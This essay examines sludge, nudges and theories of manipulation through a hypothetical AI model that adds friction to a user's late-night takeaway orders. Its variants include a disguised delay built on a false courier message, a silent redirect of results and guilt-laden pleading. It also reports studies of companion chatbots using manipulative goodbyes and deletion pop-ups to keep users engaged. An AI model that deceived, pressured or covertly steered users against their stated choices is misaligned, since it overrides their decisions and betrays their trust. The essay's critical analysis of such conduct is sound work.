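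Sunstein uses "sludge" descriptively, for the friction, large or small, that people face when they want to go in one direction or another. It can be for good or for bad. In an example close to Dana's case, people whom good choice architecture steers towards healthy food may face sludge when they look for unhealthy food. *Cognitive Framework of Nudge and Sludge* also uses the term neutrally, for any intervention that deters an action by increasing "decision friction". Sunstein's 2021 book *Sludge*, which Newall quotes, refers to "frictions that separate people from what they want to get". That wording depends on what the person wants, and Dana wants two conflicting things.

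Other writers define sludge by its effect. According to Newall, Shahab and Lades (2021) count only excessive friction that inhibits beneficial actions. Newall himself wants a definition that mirrors "nudge", covering many techniques besides friction and picking out those that leave people worse off, as judged by themselves. It is also possible to ask whose interests the friction serves. The open delay comes out differently on these tests:

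| What makes friction sludge | Is the open delay sludge? |
|---|---|
| Bad intentions | No, because the assistant means well |
| Nothing more than being friction | Yes, though it may be the good kind |
| Separating people from what they want | Yes if she wants the meal, no if she wants to keep her resolution |
| Being excessive and inhibiting a beneficial action | Only if the meal would do her good and the wait is too long |
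| Leaving people worse off by their own judgement | It depends on what she thinks of it afterwards |
| Serving the provider at the user's expense | Not unless the provider gains from it and she loses |

If sludge is defined by bad intent, a well-meaning assistant can't produce any, however much of people's time it wastes. If it is defined by its effect, as whatever leaves Dana worse off by her own judgement, nobody can identify it at 11 pm, since she may not know until the morning. Sunstein's neutral usage avoids both problems, but under it, calling the open delay sludge is no criticism. Newall objects to this usage because a campaign to reduce sludge is harder to explain if some sludge is good.

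### Every nudge makes something else harder

Mills (2020) argues in *Nudge/sludge symmetry* that nudges and sludge are the same kind of thing. A nudge lowers the friction on one option relative to the others, and sludge raises it. Because this friction is relative, lowering it for one option raises it for the rest. Suppose Dana would normally find either the recipe or the restaurant in two seconds, but the silent redirect makes the restaurant take eight. By sorting one list, the assistant has both nudged her towards the recipe and put sludge in front of the restaurant.

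Mills recognises three types of friction: hedonic, social and obscurant. His account therefore covers more than waiting and form-filling. It includes an assistant that makes ordering from a restaurant unpleasant and socially awkward by pleading with the user, or makes the restaurant harder to notice by silently redirecting them. It also undermines the simple rule that nudges are good and sludge is bad, since every nudge brings some sludge with it. According to Newall, Mills therefore needs two more terms: "Pareto" for a nudge or sludge that improves the welfare of the person it influences, and "rent-seeking" for one that reduces it. A graphic warning on a cigarette packet is sludge against smoking, but it may help a smoker who is struggling to quit. Newall suspects that these terms may matter more to policymakers than "nudge" and "sludge" do.

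Mills is right about steering, but his symmetry leaves out the burden friction puts on the user. An assistant could make cooking ten minutes easier relative to ordering by holding Dana's order for ten minutes, or by having the ingredients delivered that afternoon, washed and chopped. Both change the difference between the two options by the same amount, but if Dana orders anyway, she loses ten minutes only in the first case. Whichever direction it pushes her, good friction has to get her something she values enough to justify the delay or effort, and somebody else's gain must not be the real reason for it.

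### What obstacles are good for

Sunstein lists five possible justifications for sludge: checking that people are eligible for a benefit, countering poor self-control, protecting privacy, directing scarce goods to those who most want them, and collecting useful data. Only self-control fits Dana. Software already makes people confirm that they want to delete a file or send an email without a subject line, and Sunstein thinks such prompts can be an excellent idea. Some governments impose waiting periods for larger decisions. California requires ten days before any gun purchase, and a divorce in Massachusetts becomes final 90 days after the initial judgment.

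Some evidence suggests that waiting periods affect some decisions more than others. Sunstein cites research by Wie and Kim on South Korea, where a mandatory cooling-off period reduced the final divorce rate. It affected couples who blamed personality differences or financial distress, but had no significant effect where the cause was dishonesty, abuse or discord with other family members. One reading is that a pause changes decisions that depend on a bad month, but not those with a more lasting cause. A defender of the open delay would hope it works the same way on decisions that depend on a craving. But for someone leaving an abusive spouse, a wait that won't change her mind is only a burden.

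A defender might also borrow the argument about scarce goods, that people show how much they want something by what they will put up with to get it. If Dana sits through ten minutes, she presumably really wants the food. Sunstein observes that requiring time and effort instead of money doesn't discriminate against people who are short of money, but may discriminate against people who are short of time. Ten minutes is a larger part of Dana's evening if she has just come off a late shift than if she has been on the sofa since seven. People also differ in patience, and the delay is partly meant to counter impatience, so the people it could help most may also be the ones it annoys most.

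Sunstein concludes that most defences of sludge are far more attractive in principle than in practice. Gosline (2022) is more hopeful about friction. *Why AI Customer Journeys Need More Friction* argues to marketers, who tend to treat all friction as a "pain point", that some of it can help customers choose better if companies learn to tell good friction from bad.

### A small sludge audit

A company could start by counting. Sunstein wants "Sludge Audits" to become routine in public and private institutions, and the American government already produces the raw material for one. It estimated that federal paperwork took Americans 9.78 billion hours in 2015, which he values at $195.6 billion, at $20 an hour. An audit of Dana's assistant could use the same approach on a much smaller scale:

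hours lost = seconds added × requests a month × share of requests that did not need the friction ÷ 3,600

The figures that follow are invented. Suppose people who have said they want to cut down place 120,000 late-night orders a month, and 75 per cent of these orders don't need the friction because the user has already thought about the order or wouldn't regret the meal. The open delay adds only 60 seconds on average because most people skip it.

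| Version | Average seconds added | Hours lost on orders that did not need it | Regretted orders prevented | Minutes lost per order prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 4 | 100 | 3,000 | 2 |
| Open delay | 60 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 15 |
| Disguised delay | 600 | 15,000 | 9,000 | 100 |

The open delay wastes 15 minutes for each regretted meal it prevents, but the reminder alone would have prevented half of those meals. Replacing the reminder with the open delay prevents 3,000 more and wastes another 1,400 hours, or 28 minutes for each extra meal prevented. An audit that compared the open delay only with doing nothing would miss this higher figure.

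The result depends heavily on the share of orders that did not need the friction, which is also the least certain figure. If that share is 95 per cent instead of 75, the hours lost to the open delay rise only from 1,500 to 1,900, but the orders that could benefit fall from 30,000 to 6,000. If the delay still prevents one in five of those, it prevents 1,200, with 95 minutes lost for each order prevented. A company that overestimates how often its users regret their orders can therefore make a bad design look good.

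The table also gives everyone's minutes equal weight, although a few night-shift workers may lose most of them. Nor does it measure honesty. The disguised delay prevents the most orders of the three, but it would be dishonest however little time it took.

### Keeping people from leaving

A company that earns more the longer people stay can profit from the lost time that this audit counts as a burden. Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, make their money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user says goodbye. Users said goodbye, as they would to a person, in 23 per cent of conversations with an older chatbot, Cleverbot, and in about 12 per cent in two other sets of conversations. They were more likely to do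 so the more messages they had exchanged.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. They collected 200 replies to this message from each app, and two of the researchers classified the replies by hand. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used at least one tactic that they judged emotionally manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer if the user left, hinted at something the user would miss, or described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support well-being, produced no such replies.

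To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion the researchers had built and then say goodbye to it. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. When the companion replied with a plain goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent an average of 0.23 messages. When it said it had one more thing to say before they went, those averages rose to 98 seconds and 3.60 messages. The other four manipulative replies also kept people there longer than the plain one, though by less. The paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" refers to the increase in messages, while the time people stayed rose only about sixfold.

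Participants' questionnaire answers suggested that they stayed out of curiosity about the promised remark, or because other replies from the companion angered them and they wrote back to object, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the participants told the companion again that they meant to leave. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the promised remark worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

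The experiments show that friction can keep people in a conversation they have said they want to end. But the participants were paid, used the companion once, and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. An extra 82 seconds is a small loss, and the experiments do not show what happens to someone who gets such replies every night.

Customers would sometimes punish companies for this. When De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange with a fictional companion, the needy reply and the arm-grabbing made them much more likely to say they would stop using the app or warn others about it. The promise of one more remark had no such effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, so a company worried only about its reputation would have little reason to remove it. That promise had also kept people in the conversation longest in the earlier experiment.

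The study does not establish why the apps send these messages. Developers may have asked for them, or the models may have learned them in training without anyone intending it. If sludge requires bad intentions, whether these messages count as sludge depends on which explanation is right. The explanation makes little difference to the person trying to leave, which is a good reason to judge commercial friction by its effect and by who gains from it.

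Users who try to delete their accounts can meet the same kind of resistance. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that character.ai, one of the companion services in the audit, shows them a pop-up that asks whether they are sure and continues, "You'll lose everything…the love we shared…and the memories we have together." Researchers at the University of British Columbia analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they might be, and regard chatbot design as one contributing factor. These posts can't show how many people the pop-up persuades to stay.

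A confirmation step is reasonable here, since someone might delete years of conversations by mistake. "This will permanently delete your chats" would be enough to prevent that. The line about love adds no information about what deletion does, and only makes it harder to go through with. Dana's reminder and the pleading differ in much the same way, except that her assistant, as far as the case describes, has no stake in whether she eats.

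### Would the provider pay for it?

A company may also profit from friction that reduces use. Suppose a chatbot provider charges a flat monthly fee. Each answer costs the provider money for computing, so its heaviest users may cost more than they pay. It could make them wait, call the wait a pause for reflection, and save money. The same pause would reduce revenue for a provider funded by advertising. Friction that discourages use is therefore not evidence of good faith unless one knows how the provider earns its money.

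In Dana's case, a provider that takes a commission on each order loses money whenever the open delay works, while one that charges a flat fee loses nothing. The silent redirect could be profitable if a supermarket paid to have its ingredients in the recipe. The pleading probably costs a flat-fee provider more in computing than placing the order would, but a provider that charged by the message would earn money from every appeal.

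This suggests that friction is legitimate only if the provider would still add it when doing so lost money. This test correctly rules out a companion's goodbye message if the company uses it only to keep people chatting. It also fits a gambling case that Newall describes. Betting sites let customers limit their own deposits, but some offered a menu of suggested limits as high as £100,000 a month. The Behavioural Insights Team found that replacing the menu with an empty box cut the average limit customers set by 40 per cent. Writing in 2022, Newall knew of no gambling site that had made the change since the finding became public. Lower limits probably reduce takings, so this is roughly what one would expect of companies that offer protective tools only while they cost little.

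As a condition of legitimacy, though, the test is too strict. A company might ask people to confirm before they delete a file only because recovering lost files raises its support costs. It would drop the question if asking it lost money, but the question is still useful and hardly anyone objects to it. Or suppose that two companies give Dana the same reminder, and only one of them would keep it at a loss. The less committed company may deserve less credit, but it has not treated her any worse, since her wait and her meal are the same with both. The test also needs to specify the size of the loss, because a firm close to bankruptcy might be unable to afford even a reminder it sincerely believes in.

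Passing the test doesn't make friction acceptable, either. A charity opposed to takeaway might willingly lose money on an assistant that pleaded with Dana every night or lied to her about couriers.

The test works better for deciding how far to trust a provider. People can see where a company adds friction now, but they can't observe what it would do in a hypothetical case where it would lose money. Many services let customers subscribe online in a minute but make them phone to cancel. If these services were worried about hasty decisions, they would slow down subscribing too. Dana could notice whether her assistant ever asks "Are you sure?" before she upgrades to its own premium plan.

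## Manipulation as bypassing reason

A provider that gains nothing from friction may still add it in an objectionable way, as a charity would if it lied to Dana about couriers. Such methods are commonly thought wrong because they bypass a person's reason. Dana does what the assistant steers her to do, but her own thinking did not lead her there, or did so only because the assistant had interfered with it. Many philosophers define manipulation in roughly this way, but they disagree about what bypassing reason involves, and the silent redirect is manipulative on only some of their definitions.

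### Influence that escapes notice

An influence literally bypasses reason when it produces behaviour with no input from deliberation. The usual example is a subliminal message, such as "Brush your teeth!" in Hausman and Welch's thought experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, such messages almost certainly work far less well than people imagine, and a definition based on them would be much too strict. It would exclude guilt trips and emotional blackmail, because the victim still thinks about what to do. It would also exclude all six versions of Dana's case, because she considers whether to wait even when the assistant lies about couriers.

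*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a less demanding definition, under which manipulation is hidden influence. Manipulating someone means influencing their decision-making intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting its vulnerabilities. The influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily notice it by trying to understand what was affecting them. Deception is a special case. In the paper's example, someone who wants the house cleaned falsely tells their partner that their mother is coming to visit, and the partner makes a rational decision based on a false belief. The disguised delay works on Dana in the same way.

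Susser and colleagues don't think all nudges are manipulative. Nutrition labels are not, because they encourage people to slow down and reflect. Placing healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is "plausibly manipulative", because it is meant to influence people without their awareness and takes advantage of a bias. By the same reasoning, the reminder and the open delay are not manipulative, but the silent redirect probably is.

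It is unclear how well hidden the redirect is. Dana can see the recipe at the top of the list, and she could easily learn why it is there if she asked and the assistant told her. But she would first have to suspect something. Susser and colleagues point out that people stop paying attention to an interface once they are used to it, and a list sorted to steer her looks like any other list. It seems fair to call the influence hidden, though it would be better hidden if the assistant dodged her question.

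They also hold that manipulation harms people even when it leads them towards goals they chose themselves, because it damages the process of deciding. In their example, a bad habit someone has fought all his life suddenly disappears. He would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. If the redirect worked for a month, Dana might instead wrongly credit her willpower, and then order takeaway every night on a holiday when she was using a different app.

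*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology reduces anyone's autonomy. This caution is reasonable for autonomy as a capacity, which one sorted list is unlikely to damage. But autonomy is also an entitlement, and the assistant can disregard Dana's entitlement to make up her own mind without reducing her ability to do so.

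Hidden influence is a poor description of the pleading, however. Nagging is a standard example of manipulation, and it is usually obvious. When a teenager nags for a new phone, his parents know what he is doing and what he wants. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use guilt or temptation openly have usually tried to hide it and failed. They say we may call such people manipulative, but strictly speaking these people have not succeeded in manipulating anyone. This does not fit Dana's assistant, which does not try to hide its appeals and might well succeed with them. The assistant's intention is also plain, so it does not fit the philosopher Radim Belohrad's view that manipulators hide their real intention. The pleading is easier to explain as a kind of pressure.

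### Influence that damages reasoning

Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford entry, wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On one interpretation, a manipulator introduces non-rational influences into someone's deliberation. The influence need not be hidden, so this account covers the pleading, which relies on guilt. It also covers the silent redirect, since being first on a list is no reason to eat something.

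Unfortunately, the account also covers much that isn't manipulation. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet tells nothing new to a smoker who already knows that smoking causes cancer. It works by frightening or disgusting him, yet many people find it acceptable. Dressing up for a job interview is also a non-rational influence, because one good suit is little evidence of what someone is like day to day. The account may also miss some lies. The false message "Looking for couriers" gives Dana a seemingly good reason to cook, and she responds to it sensibly.

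Some philosophers therefore define manipulation by how an influence affects a person's response to reasons. The Stanford entry quotes three of them. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that make deliberation worse. By this standard, the photograph is not manipulative if it helps the smoker take seriously a danger he had known about but never felt. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

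Renzo's last clause explains what is wrong with the disguised delay even when it turns out well. Dana makes toast, which fits her resolution, but she does it because she believes there are no couriers, not because of the resolution.

The three accounts judge the silent redirect differently. On Hanna's account, the verdict depends on how Dana would have deliberated without it. A recipe at the top of the list may improve her deliberation if she would otherwise have ordered without thinking, but it worsens her deliberation if she now takes the first option she sees instead of comparing them. Gorin's account seems to count against the redirect whatever its effect on her, because a place at the top of the list would have made a bad option more attractive too. On Renzo's account, the assistant's aim is decisive. The aim is for Dana to cook, which she has reason to do, and it may not matter to that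 aim why she does it. That is different from trying to make her act for a bad reason, though a designer who chose this method because it doesn't depend on her reasons would have a weak defence.

All three accounts also have to specify which reasons count. Dana's health, her resolution and her hunger all give her reasons at 11 pm, and someone who thinks that hunger should outweigh the others tonight will say that the redirect made her respond less well to her reasons. The assistant therefore still has to choose between her evening and morning judgements, as it did under Thaler and Sunstein's standard.

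### Reflective and deliberative choice

Sunstein has worked on his own definition of manipulation for about ten years. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He includes "sufficiently" because the definition would otherwise cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice, or a vivid campaign against texting while driving. The word is vague, and he thinks it should be, because manipulation comes in degrees.

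He also suggests that manipulation can be recognised by the "justified sense of ex post betrayal" that people often have when they discover it. The feeling has to be justified because his standard is whether an influence actually engaged someone's deliberation, regardless of what she believes. He rejects a definition by the philosopher Anne Barnhill that limits manipulation to influences typically or probably not in a person's interest, because someone may be manipulated into buying a car that he goes on to enjoy.

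*Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) changes the wording, defining manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The change could matter when the assistant asks Dana why she wants the food. The question certainly engages her deliberation, but if she has already thought the matter over, she may feel that the assistant has shown little respect for that deliberation. It would still be odd to call a plain question manipulative, so the older wording is clearer in this case.

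The accounts give these verdicts on whether each version is manipulative:

| Version | No input from deliberation | Hidden influence | Non-rational influence | Worsens the response to reasons | Does not sufficiently engage deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | No | No | No | No | No |
| Question | No | No | No | No | No |
| Open delay | No | No | Only if it works by tedium | Only if tedium replaces thought | No |
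| Disguised delay | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Silent redirect | No | Probably | Yes | Disputed | Mildly |
| Pleading | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Probably |

Sunstein discusses several cases close to Dana's. He says that reminding someone of a bill is not manipulation. In one of his introductory cases, a father who wants his adult child to visit him in a remote part of Nebraska mentions the years he spent raising the child and how little time he may have left. The assistant's pleading resembles the father's, but it has less excuse because the assistant has no such history with Dana.

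His discussion of default rules bears on the silent redirect. People often stay with a default through inertia, but he does not consider the choice of a default manipulative as long as officials are not hiding or suppressing anything. He adds that people reject defaults they dislike when opting out is easy. Dana can easily scroll past the recipe, but the assistant is hiding its reason for putting it there. If she found out, she would have grounds to feel slightly betrayed, though much less than if she learned that the courier shortage was a lie. The redirect therefore seems mildly manipulative.

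Sunstein also asks why a manipulator who cared about someone's welfare wouldn't simply try to persuade her. The manipulator may have a reason if time is short or she lacks the capacity to decide. Neither condition applies to Dana's assistant, which could remind her of her resolution.

### Whether a nudge can supply a reason

All this assumes that the order of a list influences people without giving them a reason. The philosopher Neil Levy denies this in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). He argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to psychological mechanisms whose function is to respond to such reasons. People may not notice that they are responding to a reason, but that is also true of much ordinary good judgement. Levy concludes that refusing to nudge may threaten autonomy more than nudging does, because it withholds good reasons from people.

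Candidates at the top of a ballot paper get a small advantage, even where officials draw the order by lot, so the mechanism evidently responds to things that are not reasons. Levy treats such cases as misfires. Parmer is somewhat sympathetic but thinks this view needs more support. Levy describes the mechanisms as fast, effortless and typically unconscious, and Parmer objects that these are only symptoms. Nobody can tell when a mechanism has misfired until someone explains how it works.

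Levy's idea is plausible for some lists. If a waiter names one dish first, a customer may reasonably take it as a recommendation. Dana could take the recipe's position the same way, but she would probably misunderstand it. She asked for takeaway, so she would expect the top result to be the best match for her request. The recipe is actually first because the assistant thinks she should not have asked for takeaway, so if the redirect gives her a reason, it is the wrong one.

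Parmer's own explanation is that nudges work through heuristics, simple rules that people use to decide without considering everything. One such rule is to take the first option that is good enough. A nudge makes it possible to use the rule. A person is nudged when something triggers her disposition to use it, but she performs a nudged action only if she then acts on that disposition. At 11 pm, choosing the first acceptable dinner is a good rule, and Dana still decides what is acceptable.

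Parmer derives three specifications for responsible nudging from this. The rule must be a good one to reason with in the situation. Triggering it must involve the person's own view of what matters. And she must be able to interrupt it when she sees reason to choose differently, for instance if she suspects that whoever arranged the options did not have her interests in mind. Parmer says that nobody has directly studied whether such thoughts do interrupt a nudge. The silent redirect can meet the first two specifications but does badly on the third. Nothing suggests to Dana that the list is meant to stop her ordering, so she is unlikely to have the thought that would make her scroll on.

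Meeting all three would not rule out manipulation. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better, similarly priced snacks by the tills. Customers take the first snack that seems good enough. They judge it by their own standards and could look further, so they may be reasoning well, and the grocer relies on that. His scheme works even better when the snack satisfies a desire they wholly endorse, because they then have no wish to stop themselves. Parmer says this exploits someone's self-guidance to undermine her autonomy in other respects.

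If a supermarket paid to put the recipe at the top of the list, Dana's assistant would be in the same position as the grocer. Without the payment, the assistant is easier to defend because it is steering her towards a goal she chose, though she may have abandoned that goal since.

### The argument from a pause

Designers who defend friction usually rely on what a pause can do for reflection. Applied to Dana, their argument is this:

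1. Dana's late-night order is a habit, and she makes it with little reflection.
2. A pause gives her room to reflect.
3. Whatever gives her room to reflect does not bypass her reason.
4. So friction that creates a pause does not bypass her reason.

The conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone. The premise about habit is there to show that the pause is worth having.

That premise may be false on any given night. Dana may have thought about her dinner all the way home on the bus. A habit can also come from earlier thinking, as when someone has tried every curry on a menu and now always orders the same one. Susser and colleagues allow for this in their account of autonomy, which does not require a person to reflect on every action as long as she could reflect on her motives and endorse them. An order that Dana places without thinking may therefore be entirely her own, and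 her lack of reflection is not in itself a fault for the assistant to correct.

The pause gives Dana time to reflect, but she may spend the ten minutes watching videos, or cancel because she is bored or annoyed. Experiments would have to show how often people use such pauses to think, but the design of the delay already makes some difference. In the open delay, the assistant places the order after ten minutes if she does nothing, and she can press a button to skip the wait at any time. Boredom alone is therefore more likely to make her press the button than give up the meal. In the disguised delay, she has no button and can stop waiting only by giving up the meal. Her craving might also fade without any thought. That would not be reasoning, but it would not bypass her reason either, because she would still decide for herself, with a weaker craving.

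The third premise is false as stated. The disguised delay gives Dana as much time to think as the open one, but she spends it reasoning from a false belief. Each round of pleading also gives her a little more time, but the assistant spends it reproaching her. A defender can repair the premise by adding that the assistant must not mislead or pressure her during the pause. The argument then covers the open delay, the question and the reminder, which holds the order just long enough for one true sentence. It doesn't cover the silent redirect, which creates no real pause and may work best if she doesn't stop to think.

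Levy's earlier work gives the repaired argument some support. *Nudges in a post-truth world* discusses "nudges to reason", which change what people do by making their beliefs more responsive to genuine evidence. He considers the objection that even these nudges take advantage of non-rational features of the mind. The philosopher Geoff Keeling argued that they fail to respect autonomy, and Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, answers that Keeling has shown at most that they may threaten it when used in certain ways and circumstances. The open delay would be a nudge to reason of a sort if the wait and the explanation led Dana to give her resolution the weight she thinks it deserves, but not if she cancelled only because waiting is dull.

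If Dana has already thought it over, the pause adds nothing. It still doesn't bypass her reason, so on these accounts it isn't manipulation. She could object only that it wastes her time or insults her.

### A moral right and a legal ban

Sunstein now thinks that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, and *Manipulation As Theft* (Sunstein, 2022) gives two arguments for it. A Kantian can say that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. Someone who cares only about welfare can say that it replaces the choice of the person affected, who probably knows most about her own situation, with that of an outsider who knows less. The welfare argument is weaker when Dana has told the assistant her goal, although the assistant still doesn't know what kind of evening she has had.

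Sunstein is more cautious about the law. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), he warns that a general legal right could be too vague and too broad, and proposes starting with the worst practices, those that amount to theft, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he was asked why a new definition was needed and pointed to AI, algorithms and social media, which can keep people engaged for hours. On this view, the disguised delay is a theft of ten minutes from Dana, but it is a very small one and the assistant doesn't benefit from it.

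Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

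The Article combines several of the philosophers' ideas. Its subliminal techniques influence people with little or no input from deliberation, and its test of an informed decision concerns damage to reasoning. The Act's preamble adds that people may be aware of a technique and still be unable to control or resist it, so a technique doesn't have to be hidden. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices describe manipulative techniques as ones that undermine autonomy and free choice, often by exploiting cognitive biases. The guidelines contrast these techniques with lawful persuasion, which is transparent and leaves people free to decide.

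Mild friction falls outside the ban because the ban requires significant harm. Under the guidelines, significance depends on factors such as how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the person is. One example is a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up habits such as smoking. Users may suffer some discomfort and stress, but this does not count as significant harm because it is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. At worst, Dana's silent redirect or the disguised delay makes her eat late or go to bed hungry. If the chatbot is outside the ban, both of these certainly are too, even though the delay is plainly deceptive.

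The pleading could be manipulative with a different user. If the person ordering at 11 pm had an eating disorder, an assistant might seriously harm her by telling her every night that she was letting herself down.

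## Manipulation as trickery, pressure or carelessness

The pleading seems a clearer case of manipulation than the silent redirect, even though it hardly bypasses Dana's reason, since she notices it and thinks about it. Cases like this lead many philosophers to define manipulation by something other than bypassing reason. Some define it by what the manipulator does, which may be to trick or pressure the other person. Others define it by the manipulator's attitude, which is hard to apply to software because software may not have one.

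### Leading someone astray

The trickery account treats lying as one form of manipulation among others. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone who adjusts another person's psychological levers of belief, desire and emotion, each of which has ideal settings. Ideally, people believe what is true, attend to what is relevant, and most strongly desire to do what they think they have most reason to do. Their emotions suit the situation and make each fact stand out only as much as it matters. To act manipulatively is to try to move someone's levers away from these settings.

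The disguised delay is an easy case of manipulation by trickery, since the assistant tries to give Dana a false belief about couriers. Only the attempt counts, so it would still be manipulation if she saw through the message or if couriers happened to be scarce that night. Noggle compares this to lying, because someone who asserts something he believes is false has lied even if it turns out to be true.

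True statements can be tricks too. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. When she and her partner Jack discuss whose family to visit for the holidays, he mentions the layoffs, which have nothing to do with the decision, so that she will be too anxious to resist him. Dana's resolution is directly relevant to whether she orders takeaway at 11 pm. Reminding her of it is a trick only if she then gives it more weight than it deserves, and one short sentence is unlikely to make her do that. She might if the assistant displayed the resolution in red at every step of the order, or if it knew that she had missed lunch and didn't mention it.

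Noggle judges how much weight a fact deserves by the influencer's own view of what would be ideal for the other person, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls his account influencer-centred. Noggle argues that this standard keeps the parallel with lying, and that people can obey a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it. He accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a racist who sincerely thinks racial fears are reasonable does not manipulate people by stirring up those fears, although the racist does something else that is wrong and possibly worse.

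This standard gives strange results when applied to the pleading. If a charity that opposed takeaway sincerely thought Dana should be ashamed of herself, its assistant would be pushy but not manipulative, while a company that used the same words cynically would be manipulating her. Noggle admits that people can rarely tell whether a stranger is acting manipulatively, and an assistant's provider is a stranger to nearly all its users. Jason Hanna and others instead use an objective standard, which depends on whether the guilt really is excessive. This serves Dana better because she can at least judge whether the guilt is out of proportion to a late meal.

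Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* gives two cases that help with this judgement. In the first, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father says all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear, until she feels guilty and cancels. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father says all weekend that she did wrong and should return it, until she feels guilty and does. Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation. The father is equally persistent in both, so the difference seems to be that an embezzler ought to feel guilty. Dana's takeaway order is much more like the holiday case. She might reasonably feel a little disappointed in herself, but an assistant that reproaches her after every yes is trying to make her feel worse than that.

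The assistant can still be manipulating Dana even if she benefits. Barnhill requires only that manipulation be typically or probably against a person's interest, so an act can count as manipulation even when it happens to help. Her earlier draft counts it as manipulation when a nurse flirtatiously asks a stubborn patient whether he is going to make her beg, and he takes his heart medicine. The medicine is good for him, but letting flirtation settle medical decisions usually isn't. Excessive guilt is usually bad for people too, even if it saves Dana from a meal she would regret.

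### When asking becomes pressure

If the assistant dropped the reproach and only asked "Are you sure?" after every yes, it would still be nagging Dana, but without giving her a false belief or undue guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes such nagging as the main difficulty for the trickery account, which also does not easily cover peer pressure and emotional blackmail.

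The entry quotes a 1986 book on informed consent in which Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described manipulation of this kind. In their example, a physician lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the physician. He could refuse, though it would be awkward and difficult. Faden and her colleagues place such cases between rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies so much that people can hardly resist. The pleading belongs there too, because Dana can keep saying yes, but doing so takes some time and causes her some discomfort.

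Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, also quoted in the entry, think influence becomes manipulative when someone stops trying to convince the other person in good faith and tries to engineer her agreement. This suggests a way to tell when repeated questions become pressure. When the assistant first asks "Order anyway?", it doesn't know the answer. A second question can still be sincere if there is a new reason to ask, for instance if the restaurant now quotes ninety minutes or Dana answered so fast that she may have tapped by accident. If nothing new has come up by the third question, the assistant has nothing left to learn, and asking can work only by making it more tiresome to order than to give up. The wording can create pressure even the first time, as with "You're letting yourself down", which doesn't ask for information.

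The same reasoning applies from one night to the next. Dana may say yes to an order one night and decide differently the next, so a nightly reminder can remain a sincere question for a while. After she has said yes thirty nights in a row, the assistant has good evidence that she has dropped her resolution, and another reminder is close to nagging.

Asking Dana why she wants the food is a borderline case. The assistant accepts any answer, so it isn't asking to learn her reason. It may be asking to make her think, which is compatible with good faith. But if the designer was counting on her being too embarrassed to type a reason, the question is a form of pressure.

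The pressure account needs a limit, because a shop that charges for carrier bags also puts mild pressure on its customers, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed that pressure is manipulative only if it is directed at a weakness that the manipulator thinks will leave the other person unable to resist. The pleading fits, since it works on Dana's guilt about something she confided. The open delay doesn't exploit her impatience in this way, because an impatient person will press the button.

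The open delay could still be manipulation in another sense. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, distinguishes influencing someone's state of mind from arranging her situation so that she does what one wants. In an example he takes from Rudinow, Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic. When the admitting officer refuses him, Smith climbs a water tower, lets the police talk him down, and returns with them, so that the officer has to admit him. The open delay also changes Dana's situation, because it may make cooking quicker than ordering. But Dana can press a button to skip the wait, whereas Smith leaves the officer no real alternative. Without the button, the two cases would be much more alike.

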